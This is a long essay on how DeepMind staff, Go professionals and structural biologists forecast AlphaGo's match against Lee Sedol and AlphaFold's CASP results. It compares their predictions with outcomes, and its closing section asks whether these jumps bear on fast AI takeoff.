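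Maddison described this uncertainty immediately after the match, in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said internal tests had given the team confidence, but the games against Fan Hui were their only measure of AlphaGo's strength against humans, so they didn't know how good it had become against someone like Lee. He also said no one had expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did after October. If "no one" included his colleagues, even the people who could follow its progress had underestimated how much it would improve.

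DeepMind could have waited for a stronger program, so agreeing to play in March shows that the team thought it had a realistic chance. It doesn't show how large a chance, because Silver wanted to be first, and waiting would have given others time to catch up.

### Was the match 50–50?

DeepMind publicly described the match as even. The morning after AlphaGo won the first game, Hassabis told Byford that "we were telling people that we thought the match was 50-50". He said the win showed AlphaGo was as far along as the team had hoped, but no further than it had expected.

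The team's private views varied much more. Silver recalls that just before the match everyone on the team held out fingers to show how many of the five games they thought AlphaGo would win. He remembers "an amazing spread" but gives only his own answer, four. He says he based it on data. In about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misunderstanding of the position that lasted for tens of moves. It seemed to play far better than any human unless it had a delusion, when it played far worse.

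Silver's account is credible, though nobody outside the team can check what he predicted. He first gave it years after the result was known, and a prediction of exactly 4–1 is suspiciously accurate. But he gives a specific reason for the prediction, and the fault he describes was real. The team collected 100 positions that caused delusions and later used them to test AlphaZero, a successor program.

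His reasoning implies a much better chance than 50–50. If AlphaGo loses every game in which it has a delusion and wins all the others, its chance in each game is 80%. To win the match it needs at least three wins out of five. Treating the games as independent, the chances of winning exactly three, four and five are:

- **Three games:** 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5%
- **Four games:** 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%
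- **Five games:** 0.8⁵ = 32.8%

These add up to about 94%. A score of 4–1 is the most likely result, but its probability is below 50%. The same method turns the other estimates of AlphaGo's strength into chances of winning the match.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance in each game | Chance of winning the match | Chance of exactly 4–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' higher estimate from the October games | 10% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
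| Two equal players | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| Ratings published later, low end | 62% | 72% | 28% |
| Ratings published later, high end | 77% | 92% | 40% |
| One delusion in five games | 80% | 94% | 41% |

Silver's figure could have been too high. Delusions might not occur at the same rate in test games as against a champion looking for weaknesses, and nobody had measured how AlphaGo did in its other games against a player of Lee's strength. A cautious colleague could have accepted all of Silver's data and still called the match even. Suppose this colleague gave Silver's estimate of 80% per game a 53% chance of being right, and the professionals' estimate of 10% a 47% chance. AlphaGo's overall chance of winning the match would be 0.53 × 94% + 0.47 × 1%, or about 50%.

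After the first win, Hassabis said that 50–50 was "still probably right", which is harder to defend. AlphaGo now needed only two wins from four games, so it would have had a 69% chance of winning the match even if each game were a coin toss. The cautious colleague should have raised their estimate further, because a win was eight times as likely if Silver was right as it was if the professionals were. That raises the colleague's confidence in Silver from 53% to 90%, and the chance of winning the match to about 88%. Hassabis did explain his caution by saying that Lee would come back with a different strategy. But for the match to be even, AlphaGo's chance in each remaining game would have had to be only about 39%. He was probably being polite to Lee, or careful in public, rather than reporting a calculation.

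Later accounts can exaggerate in the other direction. In 2025 Silver told Hurley that AlphaGo had entered the match as a "massive underdog". Most professionals did expect it to lose, but the forecasting websites made it the favourite, and the description doesn't fit Silver's own four fingers either.

### What surprised the team during the match

During the games, DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's running estimate of its chance of winning, but the public couldn't. About three hours into the first game, an onlooker in the VIP room noticed Hassabis passing his phone to smiling Google executives. Silver had already whispered that it was "looking good". Michael Redmond, the professional 9 dan who was commentating, still called the game very close. Lee resigned about half an hour later.

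The staff could see from the estimate who was probably winning, but AlphaGo's moves still surprised them. Hassabis said the next morning that the team had been "pretty shocked" when AlphaGo invaded deep into Lee's territory. In the third game, Lee created a double ko, a position with two places where the players can keep recapturing stones. Silver says no Go program had ever handled one correctly. AlphaGo handled this one correctly, though the team hadn't known whether it would.

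The most famous surprise was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which commentators thought no human would play. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts that the engineers checked the program and found it had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Maddison explained at the time that AlphaGo could still choose the move because its search can override the policy network's human-like preferences when another move leads to better results.

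The team didn't immediately know that the move was good. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* (2026), an anniversary interview in Fast Company Middle East, it was unclear until much later in the game whether the move had been very clever or very stupid. In his anniversary essay, Hassabis says the move showed "incredible foresight", and the only early doubts he mentions are the commentators'. The essay alone would therefore make DeepMind seem more confident about the move at the time than it was.

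In the fourth game, AlphaGo estimated that it was winning until Lee played his 78th move, which the program had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance. The estimate then fell sharply and AlphaGo began to play strangely. According to Hurley, Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing for the next day so they could look for a bug, but they didn't find one. If Silver remembers his prediction correctly, he had expected just this kind of loss, but he didn't know which game it would happen in or whether the fault would recur in the next one.

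The team overcorrected in the fifth game. AlphaGo estimated throughout that it was winning, but its builders were convinced that it was having another delusion and that something was going badly wrong. They realised only in the last few moves that the estimate had been right. They had distrusted it because they had just seen it fail, although in the first game staff who trusted it had known the likely result before the commentators did.

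The team was further off about how much the public would care. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had imagined "maybe some people might care", but realised he was wrong by several orders of magnitude when he saw the crowds of journalists and heard that 100 million people were watching. Byford, reporting at the time, describes Hassabis as visibly amazed to hear that Korean media had published more than 3,300 articles about him overnight. Audience figures vary. The University of Toronto gives more than 60 million viewers in China for the first game, while Hassabis's 2026 essay gives more than 200 million for the match.

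### AlphaGo Zero

The team also underestimated how well AlphaGo could learn without human games. Silver says the idea came to him on his honeymoon, before the match against Lee, but the team was too busy to try it. In March 2016 Hassabis told Byford that DeepMind planned to try it within months and thought it would work. He expected training to take longer, and said learning this way wouldn't have made the program stronger.

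The result was AlphaGo Zero, which beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Hassabis had correctly predicted that the method would work, but he misjudged how strong the program would be. He made both predictions before the experiment, so they are some of the best evidence of what an insider expected.

Silver remembers being less sure. He says he thought AlphaGo Zero had about a 50/50 chance of reaching the same level as the earlier systems. He sees little value in an experiment that he is 95% confident will succeed. If other researchers choose their projects the same way, they will often be unsure about their own next result, even when they expect the field to move quickly.

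Success made Silver much bolder. In the same interview he predicted that someone with more computing power could train AlphaZero to beat the existing version 100–0. He said someone could do the same to that version a couple of years later, and that this would continue for at least the rest of his life. But once two programs play almost perfectly, the stronger one can no longer win every game. Silver answers that Go has about 10^170 positions, far too many for any computer to master completely. However, a program can play nearly perfectly without examining every position, so we can't tell from the size of the game how long the 100–0 results could continue.

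## What did structural biologists expect of protein structure prediction?

People forecasting progress in protein structure prediction had a better record to work from than those forecasting progress in Go, because CASP's public scores went back to 1994. For most of that time, the scores gave little reason for optimism.

### Ten flat years

The hardest CASP targets are the "free modelling" ones, for which researchers can find no related protein of known structure to use as a template. In the first round, models of these proteins were essentially random. After the second, according to Lupas and colleagues, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Better methods of finding a protein's distant relatives brought gains until the fifth round, in 2002. Overall progress then largely stopped until 2016, and some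 researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi describes the free-modelling scores as basically flat for about a decade before 2012.

Researchers eventually made progress by comparing related sequences. Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded chain, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Researchers can line up many versions of a protein, look for positions that change together, and infer which parts of the chain touch. Enough correct contacts will determine the overall shape.

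Researchers had been trying this since the 1990s but couldn't separate direct contacts from indirect ones. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also appear to change together, even when they are far apart. From about 2010, new statistical methods analyzed all pairs at once and removed much of this confusion.

CASP measured the improvement by taking each team's most confident predictions of contact between parts far apart along the chain and calculating what share were correct. In their overview of the 2018 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the best precision had stayed at 20% or a little higher for many years. It rose slightly in 2014, then reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Many teams improved. According to *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13*, the best group of 2016 would have finished outside the top third in 2018.

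### Xu's networks and the first AlphaFold

Much of the rise after 2016 came from deep learning. AlQuraishi credits the first major version of the approach to a group led by Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist at the University of Chicago. A protein's possible contacts form a square table, with a row and a column for every amino acid. Xu's group treated this table like an image and trained a deep network to fill it in, so that evidence about one pair of amino acids could help predict contacts between others. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi calls Xu's 2016 paper the closest thing the field had to an "ImageNet moment", when deep learning first outperformed the established methods and everyone noticed.

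The new technique took another two years to have its full effect on finished structures. In *AlphaFold at CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2019) notes that the top group at CASP12, in 2016, had made little use of deep learning, and that the leading contact method wasn't yet fully connected to software for building structures, so outside experts could see an improvement coming. A few weeks before the 2018 results became public, Xu released a version that predicted distances instead of simple contacts. It gave a probability for each range of distances between two amino acids, which might be a 10% chance of 4 to 4.5 ångströms. AlQuraishi remembers a buzz among some researchers that Xu would win.

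DeepMind won instead, with a similar idea that AlQuraishi thinks it developed independently. By his calculation, AlphaFold's gain on the free-modelling targets was about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016, or roughly "two CASPs in one". The runner-up, an automatic server from Yang Zhang's group, gained almost exactly the average amount.

AlQuraishi warned readers to be very cautious about this comparison. The average covers only two steps, from 2012 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2016, and he says that the second gain was about as large as AlphaFold's. If so, the second gain was also about 1.8 times the average, and the first was only about 0.2 times the average. AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was then roughly double the recent average but about as large as the field's previous advance, which had attracted few headlines.

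He also thought the field could have reached the same point without DeepMind. Xu had the better predictions and Zhang had the better software for turning predictions into structures, but they worked separately and largely in secret. Someone might have combined the two by 2020. That would make the first AlphaFold about two years early, though this estimate is admittedly speculative.

### AlQuraishi's forecasts

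AlQuraishi is the most useful forecaster to follow because he published a forecast with his reasoning and later described his mistakes. He had also entered CASP13 with his own method, which did badly, so he knew from experience how hard the problem was.

In his 2018 commentary, he estimated that the mean score for free-modelling targets would reach 85 in four years if the trend continued. Elsewhere in it he put "something like a solution" about five years away, and he repeated the five-year figure in the peer-reviewed version in May 2019. He had reasons to doubt that the trend would hold. New protein structures weren't appearing at an increasing rate, so researchers couldn't just wait for more data. He also suspected that people had left the conference a little too optimistic, because the arrival of DeepMind's engineers in the field was a one-time event.

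Two years later, AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved before the public knew. He guessed its median score was about 80, because he assumed DeepMind had again done in two years what he had expected to take four. A few days later he learned that the median was 92.4.

The table compares his expectations with the results. Its estimates of what each long-range forecast implied for 2020 are based on an assumption of steady progress from the first AlphaFold's median score in 2018. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives that median as 58.9 on free-modelling targets and 68.5 on all targets.

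| AlQuraishi's expectation | How the view reached the public | Result in 2020 | Miss in years | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 85 on free-modelling targets by 2022 | Published in December 2018 | Median of 87 | 2 years too late | About 15 too low |
| Mean of 85 on free-modelling targets by about 2024 | Published in May 2019 | Median of 87 | 3 to 4 years too late | About 18 too low |
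| Scores above 90 on most targets by about 2028 | Recollection in December 2020 | Median of 92.4 on all targets | About 8 years too late | About 20 too low |
| Median of 80 in DeepMind's 2020 result | Recollection in December 2020 | Median of 92.4 on all targets | None, since the date was known | 12.4 too low |

The published forecasts are for mean scores and the results are medians, so the forecast errors in points are approximate. The eight-year miss also depends on which targets AlQuraishi had in mind. He compares his private forecast with the median for all targets, but the scores he analysed in 2018 were for free modelling. On those harder targets, only about 30% of the best models scored above 90 in 2020, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues' overview of that round. If he had meant free-modelling targets alone, his milestone had not yet been reached in 2020, and the miss would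 be smaller than eight years.

His guess about the 2020 median is harder to excuse. He made it knowing that DeepMind would use the word "solved", which was a good reason to guess high, and he recalled it only weeks later. Yet he expected a gain of 11.5 points over the first AlphaFold's median for all targets, and the actual gain was 23.9.

AlQuraishi had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. He says he might previously have called such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics of the atoms. CASP's organisers had made the same assumption. In 2008 they added a category for refining rough models because they expected methods relying on patterns in data to reach a limit, after which only physics, or something like it, could supply the remaining detail. After the 2020 round they concluded that this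 assumption was apparently wrong.

### Right about the field, wrong about one laboratory

AlphaFold 2's lead over the runner-up was very unusual. The top academic groups, particularly those of Zhang and of David Baker at the University of Washington, had often finished with nearly equal results. In 2020, another group produced a better model than AlphaFold 2 for only four targets.

CASP ranks teams by how many standard deviations their models score above the average, summed over all targets. In the official table, CASP's *14th Community Wide Experiment*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and Baker's group, in second place, scored 90.8. These totals depend on the quality of the other entries, so direct measures of accuracy are more informative. *Protein Structure Prediction* uses the TM-score, which measures the similarity of two structures on a scale from 0 to 1.

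| CASP14 targets | AlphaFold 2 | Baker's group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, with a good template | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Free modelling | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| All targets | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The gap was about twice as wide on the free-modelling targets as on the easiest ones. One of the hard targets was ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. AlphaFold 2's model of it scored a GDT_TS of 87, and a model from another group scored 43, according to slides from the assessor Nick Grishin's talk (CASP, 2020).

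The other teams also improved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the automatic servers of 2020, which didn't include AlphaFold 2, performed about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018. Teams that could add human judgement did better still, so the rest of the field had overtaken the first AlphaFold within two years. AlQuraishi judged from the next-best group's results that his forecast of 4 ångströms by 2022 would have been about right for that group. He had also predicted in 2018 that academic groups could soon make substantial improvements by adopting AlphaFold's ideas, and they did.

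AlQuraishi's forecast was roughly right about the field but wrong about DeepMind. However, the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the conference, says that many teams, including the very best, had adopted the approach DeepMind presented in 2018. Without that approach, the runner-up might have fallen short of his forecast.

The 2022 round can't settle the question either, because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 2 by then and many teams had built their entries on it. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* reports that the best methods scored 90 or more on up to half of their predictions. Those scores don't show what the same teams would have achieved without AlphaFold 2.

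Contact precision had improved greatly before 2018, but it would have been a poor guide to AlphaFold 2. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports a best precision of 74.4% in 2018 and 75.1% in 2020, so even knowing the 2020 result in advance would have given a forecaster little reason to expect such a jump in the accuracy of the finished structures.

### What "solved" covered

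People who agreed about the scores could still disagree about whether the problem was solved. In their 2019 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the new methods had essentially solved the prediction of a single protein's overall fold when enough related sequences were available. The same year, AlQuraishi thought a solution for overall shape was about five years away. The organisers treated a score above about 50 as a correct fold, while AlQuraishi wanted a mean score of about 85 before he would call the problem solved. These different thresholds explain much of the apparent disagreement about timing.

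In 2020 the claim was stronger but still applied only to single protein chains. AlphaFold 2 could reliably predict the fixed shape of an ordinary chain, given a collection of related sequences. AlQuraishi counted five models out of 93 with scores below 70. Three modelled parts of larger assemblies, where neighbouring proteins can change a chain's shape. The other two modelled proteins whose structures had been determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique often used on flexible molecules, so the experiment may have been partly responsible for the mismatch.

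"Solved" did not cover how a chain folds, the different shapes a protein can adopt, or how it binds to other molecules. AlQuraishi predicted in December 2020 that moving from single chains to complexes of several proteins would be easier than the step DeepMind had just taken. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report huge gains on complexes in 2022, although predictions in the 2024 round still probably fell short of experimental accuracy. By then, most models of single proteins matched the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions of RNA, a different kind of chain molecule, remained very poor unless a related structure was available.

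### Reactions and other people's forecasts

Group 427 was still anonymous when the assessors met online in August 2020. Grishin said that the group was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist and fellow assessor, proposed a test that nobody could cheat on. His laboratory had experimental data on a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost a decade. Using group 427's model as a starting point, the laboratory solved the structure in half an hour.

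Lupas was less surprised by the group's identity. He says in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that he and most other people had guessed it was AlphaFold. They seem to have found it easy to believe that DeepMind would win again, but not that anyone would win by so much. Lupas and his colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that no one had been prepared for the result.

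Other researchers described long-standing doubts after they knew the outcome. CASP's John Moult said in DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) that he had wondered "if we'd ever get there". The structural biologist Janet Thornton told *Nature* that she had been starting to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and the Royal Society's president at the time, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

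These are reactions, not prior forecasts. Ramakrishnan named none of the people he had in mind, and his remark appeared in DeepMind's own announcement. His "decades" is also much longer than the roughly eight years by which AlQuraishi's private forecast missed. Neither DeepMind's announcement, the report in Scientific American nor the review by Lupas and colleagues cites a dated forecast from any other person or from a forecasting platform. CASP's organisers came closest in their overview of the 2018 round, where they expected the new methods to develop further by 2020 but gave no figure for the improvement.

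The Oxford student's account is more modest and perhaps more reliable. The student had chosen structure prediction as a doctoral subject, believing that a solution was still several years of work away, and now wondered whether to change topic. The student gave this account just after the result, but had made the serious commitment of choosing the subject before it.

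## What did the AlphaFold team expect, and when?

On 13 March 2016, two days before the last game against Lee Sedol, Hassabis and Silver walked through Seoul talking about what to do next. Hassabis said that they could solve protein folding. He added that he had thought so before, "but now we definitely can do it". A documentary crew filmed the conversation, which Kahn (2020) quotes in *Know when to fold ’em*. The footage supports at least part of Hassabis's recollection, ten years later, that winning the match convinced him the technology was ready for science. It is also better evidence than Silver's recollection that he thought victory at Go was inevitable, because it doesn't depend on memory. But Hassabis didn't say how long solving protein folding would take, or how accurate a program would have to be before he called the problem solved.

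### Choosing the problem

Hassabis had been interested in protein folding since at least 2009, when he heard about Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington. Players with no training in biology scored points by folding proteins into plausible shapes, and sometimes found better structures than the algorithms of the time did. According to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (Saplakoglu, 2024), Hassabis remembered the game in Seoul and thought that if a program could imitate the intuition of Go masters, perhaps another could imitate that of Foldit players.

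Every six months, DeepMind's staff had a week to work on whatever they liked. A couple of other researchers, including Richard Evans, searched for "grand challenges in biology", came across protein folding, and spent the week trying to train a program to play Foldit. John Jumper told this story to Durrani, of *Chemistry World*, after he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and David Baker. Jumper joined DeepMind only in October 2017 and went on to lead the AlphaFold team, so he probably heard the story from colleagues.

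DeepMind put about half a dozen people on protein folding in 2016. CASP's John Moult told Scientific American in August 2026 that DeepMind had picked the problem because success or failure would be clear to itself and to the world (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). The choice also made it easier for the team to forecast its own results, because it could compare its predictions with known structures whenever it wanted.

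### Wrong turns

The team's first instinct was to reuse reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. AlphaGo had done much of this by playing against itself, but Hassabis told Kahn that proteins offered no good equivalent because folding isn't a two-player game. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025) adds a second wrong direction, energy minimisation, which means searching for the protein's lowest-energy shape. Hassabis had described the first mistake by November 2020, but the second appears only in this summary of an interview Jumper gave after winning the Nobel Prize.

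The team then turned to supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The examples were sequences and structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. For CASP13 in 2018, DeepMind's networks predicted the distances between amino acids and the angles along the chain, and a separate program searched for a shape that fitted those predictions.

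DeepMind changed this last step during CASP13. At first it used fragment assembly, the field's usual method, which builds a structure by trying short pieces and keeping the combinations that fit best. Later it used gradient descent, which starts from a rough shape, calculates how a small change in each angle would affect the fit, adjusts all the angles to improve it, and repeats. *Deep Learning in Proteomics* describes the two methods' results as similar, while *3 = 1 + 2* quotes the team's finding that gradient descent did better in every category. Both could be right if the improvement was small. Either way, the team entered the blind test before it knew which of its methods was better.

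The AlphaFold team didn't expect an easy win. David Jones, a bioinformatics professor who advised the project, told Saplakoglu that the team debated whether to compete anonymously in case it embarrassed itself. He compared CASP to Formula One, where a team may think it has built the best car but doesn't know what the others have built.

### Starting again

A few months before the CASP13 conference in December 2018, Hassabis asked the team whether it was "going to go after solving this or not". If not, he said, they should look for other problems where they could have a very big impact. Jumper remembers this as the moment they decided to go on. Despite his certainty in Seoul two years earlier, Hassabis was still prepared to consider dropping the problem, though he may never have doubted that somebody could solve it.

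The first AlphaFold gave the team reasons to hesitate. According to Kahn, it was fairly inaccurate almost half the time and matched X-ray crystallography, the main experimental method, on only about three of 104 targets. Kahn writes that the team started over right after these results instead of making incremental improvements, but Jumper told Scientific American in 2020 that it had first tried to build on the old approach and stopped making progress.

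The slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), suggest that work on the new system began before the conference. After finishing the first AlphaFold, the team spent some time trying to predict structures without any evolutionary information. This forced them to set aside their highly tuned software and work out how to build physics into the network. By about October 2018, the team had a new component that turned the old system's distance predictions directly into a structure, with no separate search.

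The prototype scored about 2 GDT points lower than the first AlphaFold, but Jumper took the result as strong evidence that an "end-to-end" system would work. In such a system, networks do the whole job from the sequence to the positions of the atoms, so training can adjust every part to reduce the error in the final structure. AlQuraishi's group had already published an end-to-end method, which didn't work very well. Outside experts knew the idea, but they didn't know that DeepMind had a version almost as good as the best system in the world. AlQuraishi didn't have that information when he published his forecast two months later.

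Jumper is the only source for the October date, and he gave it only after the Nobel Prize. He repeated it in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). Its significance is easy to overstate, since a prototype that performs worse than the existing system is a mixed result, and people tend to remember the promising prototypes that later succeeded.

Jumper and AlQuraishi seem to have agreed that the field lacked new ideas. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi doubted that progress would continue without new conceptual breakthroughs. Jumper recalls believing, before he joined DeepMind, that the existing data were sufficient but the ideas weren't. Both versions of AlphaFold learned from the same set of known structures. AlQuraishi's laboratory later found that the second version was more accurate when trained on 1% of those structures than the first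 had been with all of them.

### Progress in bursts

DeepMind put Jumper in charge of the new effort, and the team grew from six people to 15 and eventually to about 20. Hassabis told Kahn that he ran such projects by alternating between two modes. In "strike mode", he pushed the team to get as much performance as possible out of an existing system. When the gains ran out, he switched to "creative mode", where he stopped pressing for results and accepted that they might get worse for a while as people tried new ideas.

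Progress was very uneven. The team spent the first three months failing to beat its CASP13 results and, in Jumper's words, "starting to really panic". Within six months the system was clearly better than the first AlphaFold, but then progress stalled again. Jumper said in an interview for *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020) that almost every six-month planning cycle included about three months of flat results and "some despair", followed by rapid gains. An insider extrapolating from the team's own graph would have forecast almost no progress during a flat period, and probably too much three months later.

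The team also had no single discovery that could have shown it had succeeded. Many outsiders credited AlphaFold 2's success to equivariance, a way of designing a network so that rotating a protein doesn't change how the network treats it. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that removing equivariance lowered the score by only 2 to 2.5 points, out of a total improvement of about 30 over the first AlphaFold. He compared the system to a baseball team that wins with 18 doubles instead of one or two home runs. The team measured these contributions by removing parts of the finished system, so the measurements are much stronger evidence than his memory of how confident he felt.

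The team was also prepared to use methods that nobody fully understood. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to tianpan.co (2026). *How DeepMind Achieved Its Protein Folding Triumph, Won the Nobel Prize* (2026), an essay about the book, relays its account that Jumper thought an opaque model that gave an answer was better than a transparent one that failed. Jumper had said much the same to Williams in 2020, so he held this view before he won the prize. It may help explain why he was willing to attempt an accuracy that CASP's organisers had expected to require physical simulation.

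### What the tests showed

The team aimed for what it called "biological relevance", meaning predictions good enough to help biologists do better experiments. No target score appears in any of the interviews. In practice, the goal meant getting close to experimental accuracy, which was harder than winning CASP or meeting AlQuraishi's standard, a mean score of 85.

In October 2019 the results started to improve so quickly that the team became nervous. On 21 November Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, who prepared the test sets, looked at predictions for about 50 proteins whose structures had recently entered the Protein Data Bank. Many were within 1.5 ångströms of the experimental structure, well below the typical error that AlQuraishi had forecast for 2022.

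Tunyasuvunakool, who describes herself as the team's pessimist, felt sick. She was sure she had let some of the test proteins into the training data, which would have allowed the system to reproduce answers it had been trained on. She and her colleagues spent several days looking for a mistake and didn't find one. Jumper remembers thinking that the system couldn't possibly know where those atoms were. The CASP assessors reacted in much the same way the following summer, when some of them suspected cheating.

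Another test was less encouraging. The team collected about 50 papers from leading journals in which researchers had used a new structure to learn something about what a protein does. AlphaFold 2's predictions came close to the published structures but missed details that the researchers' conclusions depended on. Jumper told Saplakoglu it was like finishing a race and finding out there was a second half. The team made small improvements for another six months, then ran a similar test a few weeks before CASP14 began, and this time Jumper was satisfied.

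That would have been around April 2020, a period Jumper described very differently in his interview with Williams that December. On 5 March, DeepMind had published predicted structures for several little-studied proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19. Less than a month later, a computational biologist told the team that one of the predictions was probably the best they had seen for that protein but was wrong in three ways. For example, a 2006 paper indicated that four copies of the protein join together, and the prediction didn't allow for that. The team spent a frantic month trying to make AlphaFold 2 produce the expected structure and couldn't. The earlier experiment turned out to be sound, but researchers had misinterpreted it, and almost all of the team's conclusions were right.

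Jumper called this "the moment when it got very serious". He said the team began to understand that its system was good, and better than any other he knew of that had published a prediction for the protein. If the frantic month began in early April, this happened in May at the earliest, as CASP14 was starting. This is the best date for when the team became convinced, because Jumper gave his account within days of the public result and years before the Nobel Prize.

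### Confidence during CASP14

By then AlphaFold 2 could estimate its own accuracy. It gave each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicted how well the distances to neighbouring atoms would match the experimental structure. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2020) reported in their conference talk, *AlphaFold 2*, that on most CASP14 proteins the median error of this estimate was 3.3 points. The team could calculate that error only after seeing the experimental structures, but they had the scores during the round, so they had a fairly good idea of which predictions to trust.

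One researcher ran the system each week and checked every prediction, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*. A prediction usually took less than a day, which left time to investigate low confidence or other warning signs before the deadline. The team made substantial corrections to three targets:

- **A transporter protein** can open towards either side of a cell membrane, but all five of AlphaFold 2's predictions showed almost the same shape. The team gave the network far fewer related sequences, so that it relied more on known structures with the other shape. The best of the five submitted models scored 79.3 for the whole protein, up from 60.8.
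- **An RNA polymerase** with 2,180 amino acids was much longer than the stretches of protein in the training data, and part of it came out almost unfolded. The team predicted sections separately and used them as guides for the whole chain. The average score for its nine parts rose from 67.4 to 85.4.
- **ORF8**, the coronavirus protein, had only 19 related sequences in the first search. The team found five more, ran several versions of the system many times, and mostly ranked the results by the confidence score.

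These corrections raised the average score of the team's first-choice models by only 1.14 points across all targets, far too little to explain AlphaFold 2's lead. The team also retrained the system on longer stretches of protein during the round. With that version, the manual corrections would have added 0.01 points.

A high confidence score didn't guarantee that a prediction matched the experiment. Jumper and colleagues warn that trying too many variations and keeping the one with the highest score makes the score less reliable. AlphaFold 2 could also give a high score to one real shape of a protein when the experiment had captured another. In at least one case, though, the error was in the experimental model. When other researchers reanalysed the data for the protein T1029, their new structure agreed with AlphaFold 2's prediction at a GDT_TS of 89.

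### When did the team know?

In November 2025 Jumper said on DeepMind's podcast that "we were very sure it worked even before we entered CASP". He said the team knew roughly how well it would do and that it had solved the problem. But Kahn, who interviewed the team before the results came out, reports that DeepMind was still not certain how good the system was even after the tests of November 2019.

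The team had good grounds for predicting its score. If the scores of individual proteins varied by about 15 points, a test on 50 proteins would estimate the average to within about 2 points (15 / √50). That estimate would apply to CASP if its targets were no harder and no answers had leaked into the training data. Tunyasuvunakool's search had made a leak unlikely. Jumper's claim in 2025 may therefore be accurate for the last weeks before CASP14, but he left out the nausea, the months of checking and the setback in April, as someone with hindsight bias would.

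Moult, one of CASP's organisers, told Saplakoglu that an assessor emailed him one impressive model in early summer, and he took it for a one-off. More followed, and by the end of the summer he knew that something extraordinary had happened. He wondered whether DeepMind had obtained unpublished structures, and asked Lupas for the test on the protein whose structure Lupas's laboratory had been unable to solve. A few months before the conference, Moult rang Jumper with the news. Jumper swore so loudly that his wife asked if he was all right.

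| Date | What the team knew | Time until the public result |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2018 | An end-to-end prototype was almost as good as the first AlphaFold | About 25 months |
| 21 November 2019 | Many predictions for new structures were within 1.5 ångströms | 12 months |
| About May 2020 | Its disputed coronavirus model was mostly right | 6 months |
| Late summer or autumn 2020 | CASP's organisers were astonished by its results | A few months |

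By Jumper's 2020 account, the team therefore became confident about six months before the public learned of the result. If the November test should have been enough to convince the team, the gap was at most about a year. Outsiders had one clue in between, the coronavirus predictions of March 2020, but they couldn't yet check most of them against experiments.

Silver says his conviction about Go came early, with the first network. The nearest equivalent in protein folding is the October 2018 prototype, but in interviews Jumper describes panic after it and disbelief a year later. Hassabis was convinced early, while the people doing the work became confident only as the results came in. Unlike the AlphaGo team, which had only Fan Hui to test against, the AlphaFold team could measure its program's accuracy on dozens of new structures, but it didn't know how far behind the other groups were until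 Moult called.

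## Did the jumps break the trend, and are they evidence for a fast takeoff?

AlphaGo stands out from the trend in playing strength over time, but it looks much more ordinary on a graph of playing strength against computing power and staff. Adjusting for those resources explains less of AlphaFold 2's success, because DeepMind used the same protein structures as everyone else.

People also use the two systems as evidence about takeoff, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI progress tends to jump, takeoff could be over before anyone had time to respond.

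### What DeepMind put into AlphaGo

Soon after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Brundage argued that people should compare AlphaGo with a resource-adjusted trend, which accounts for computing power, staff and data as well as time. The largest version DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics chips (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. This was far more hardware than any earlier Go program was reported to have used.

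Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gives lower figures, 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, or about 25 times as many as the single-computer version. The article applies them to the match in Seoul, but they come from a paper DeepMind published six weeks earlier, so they describe the program that beat Fan Hui.

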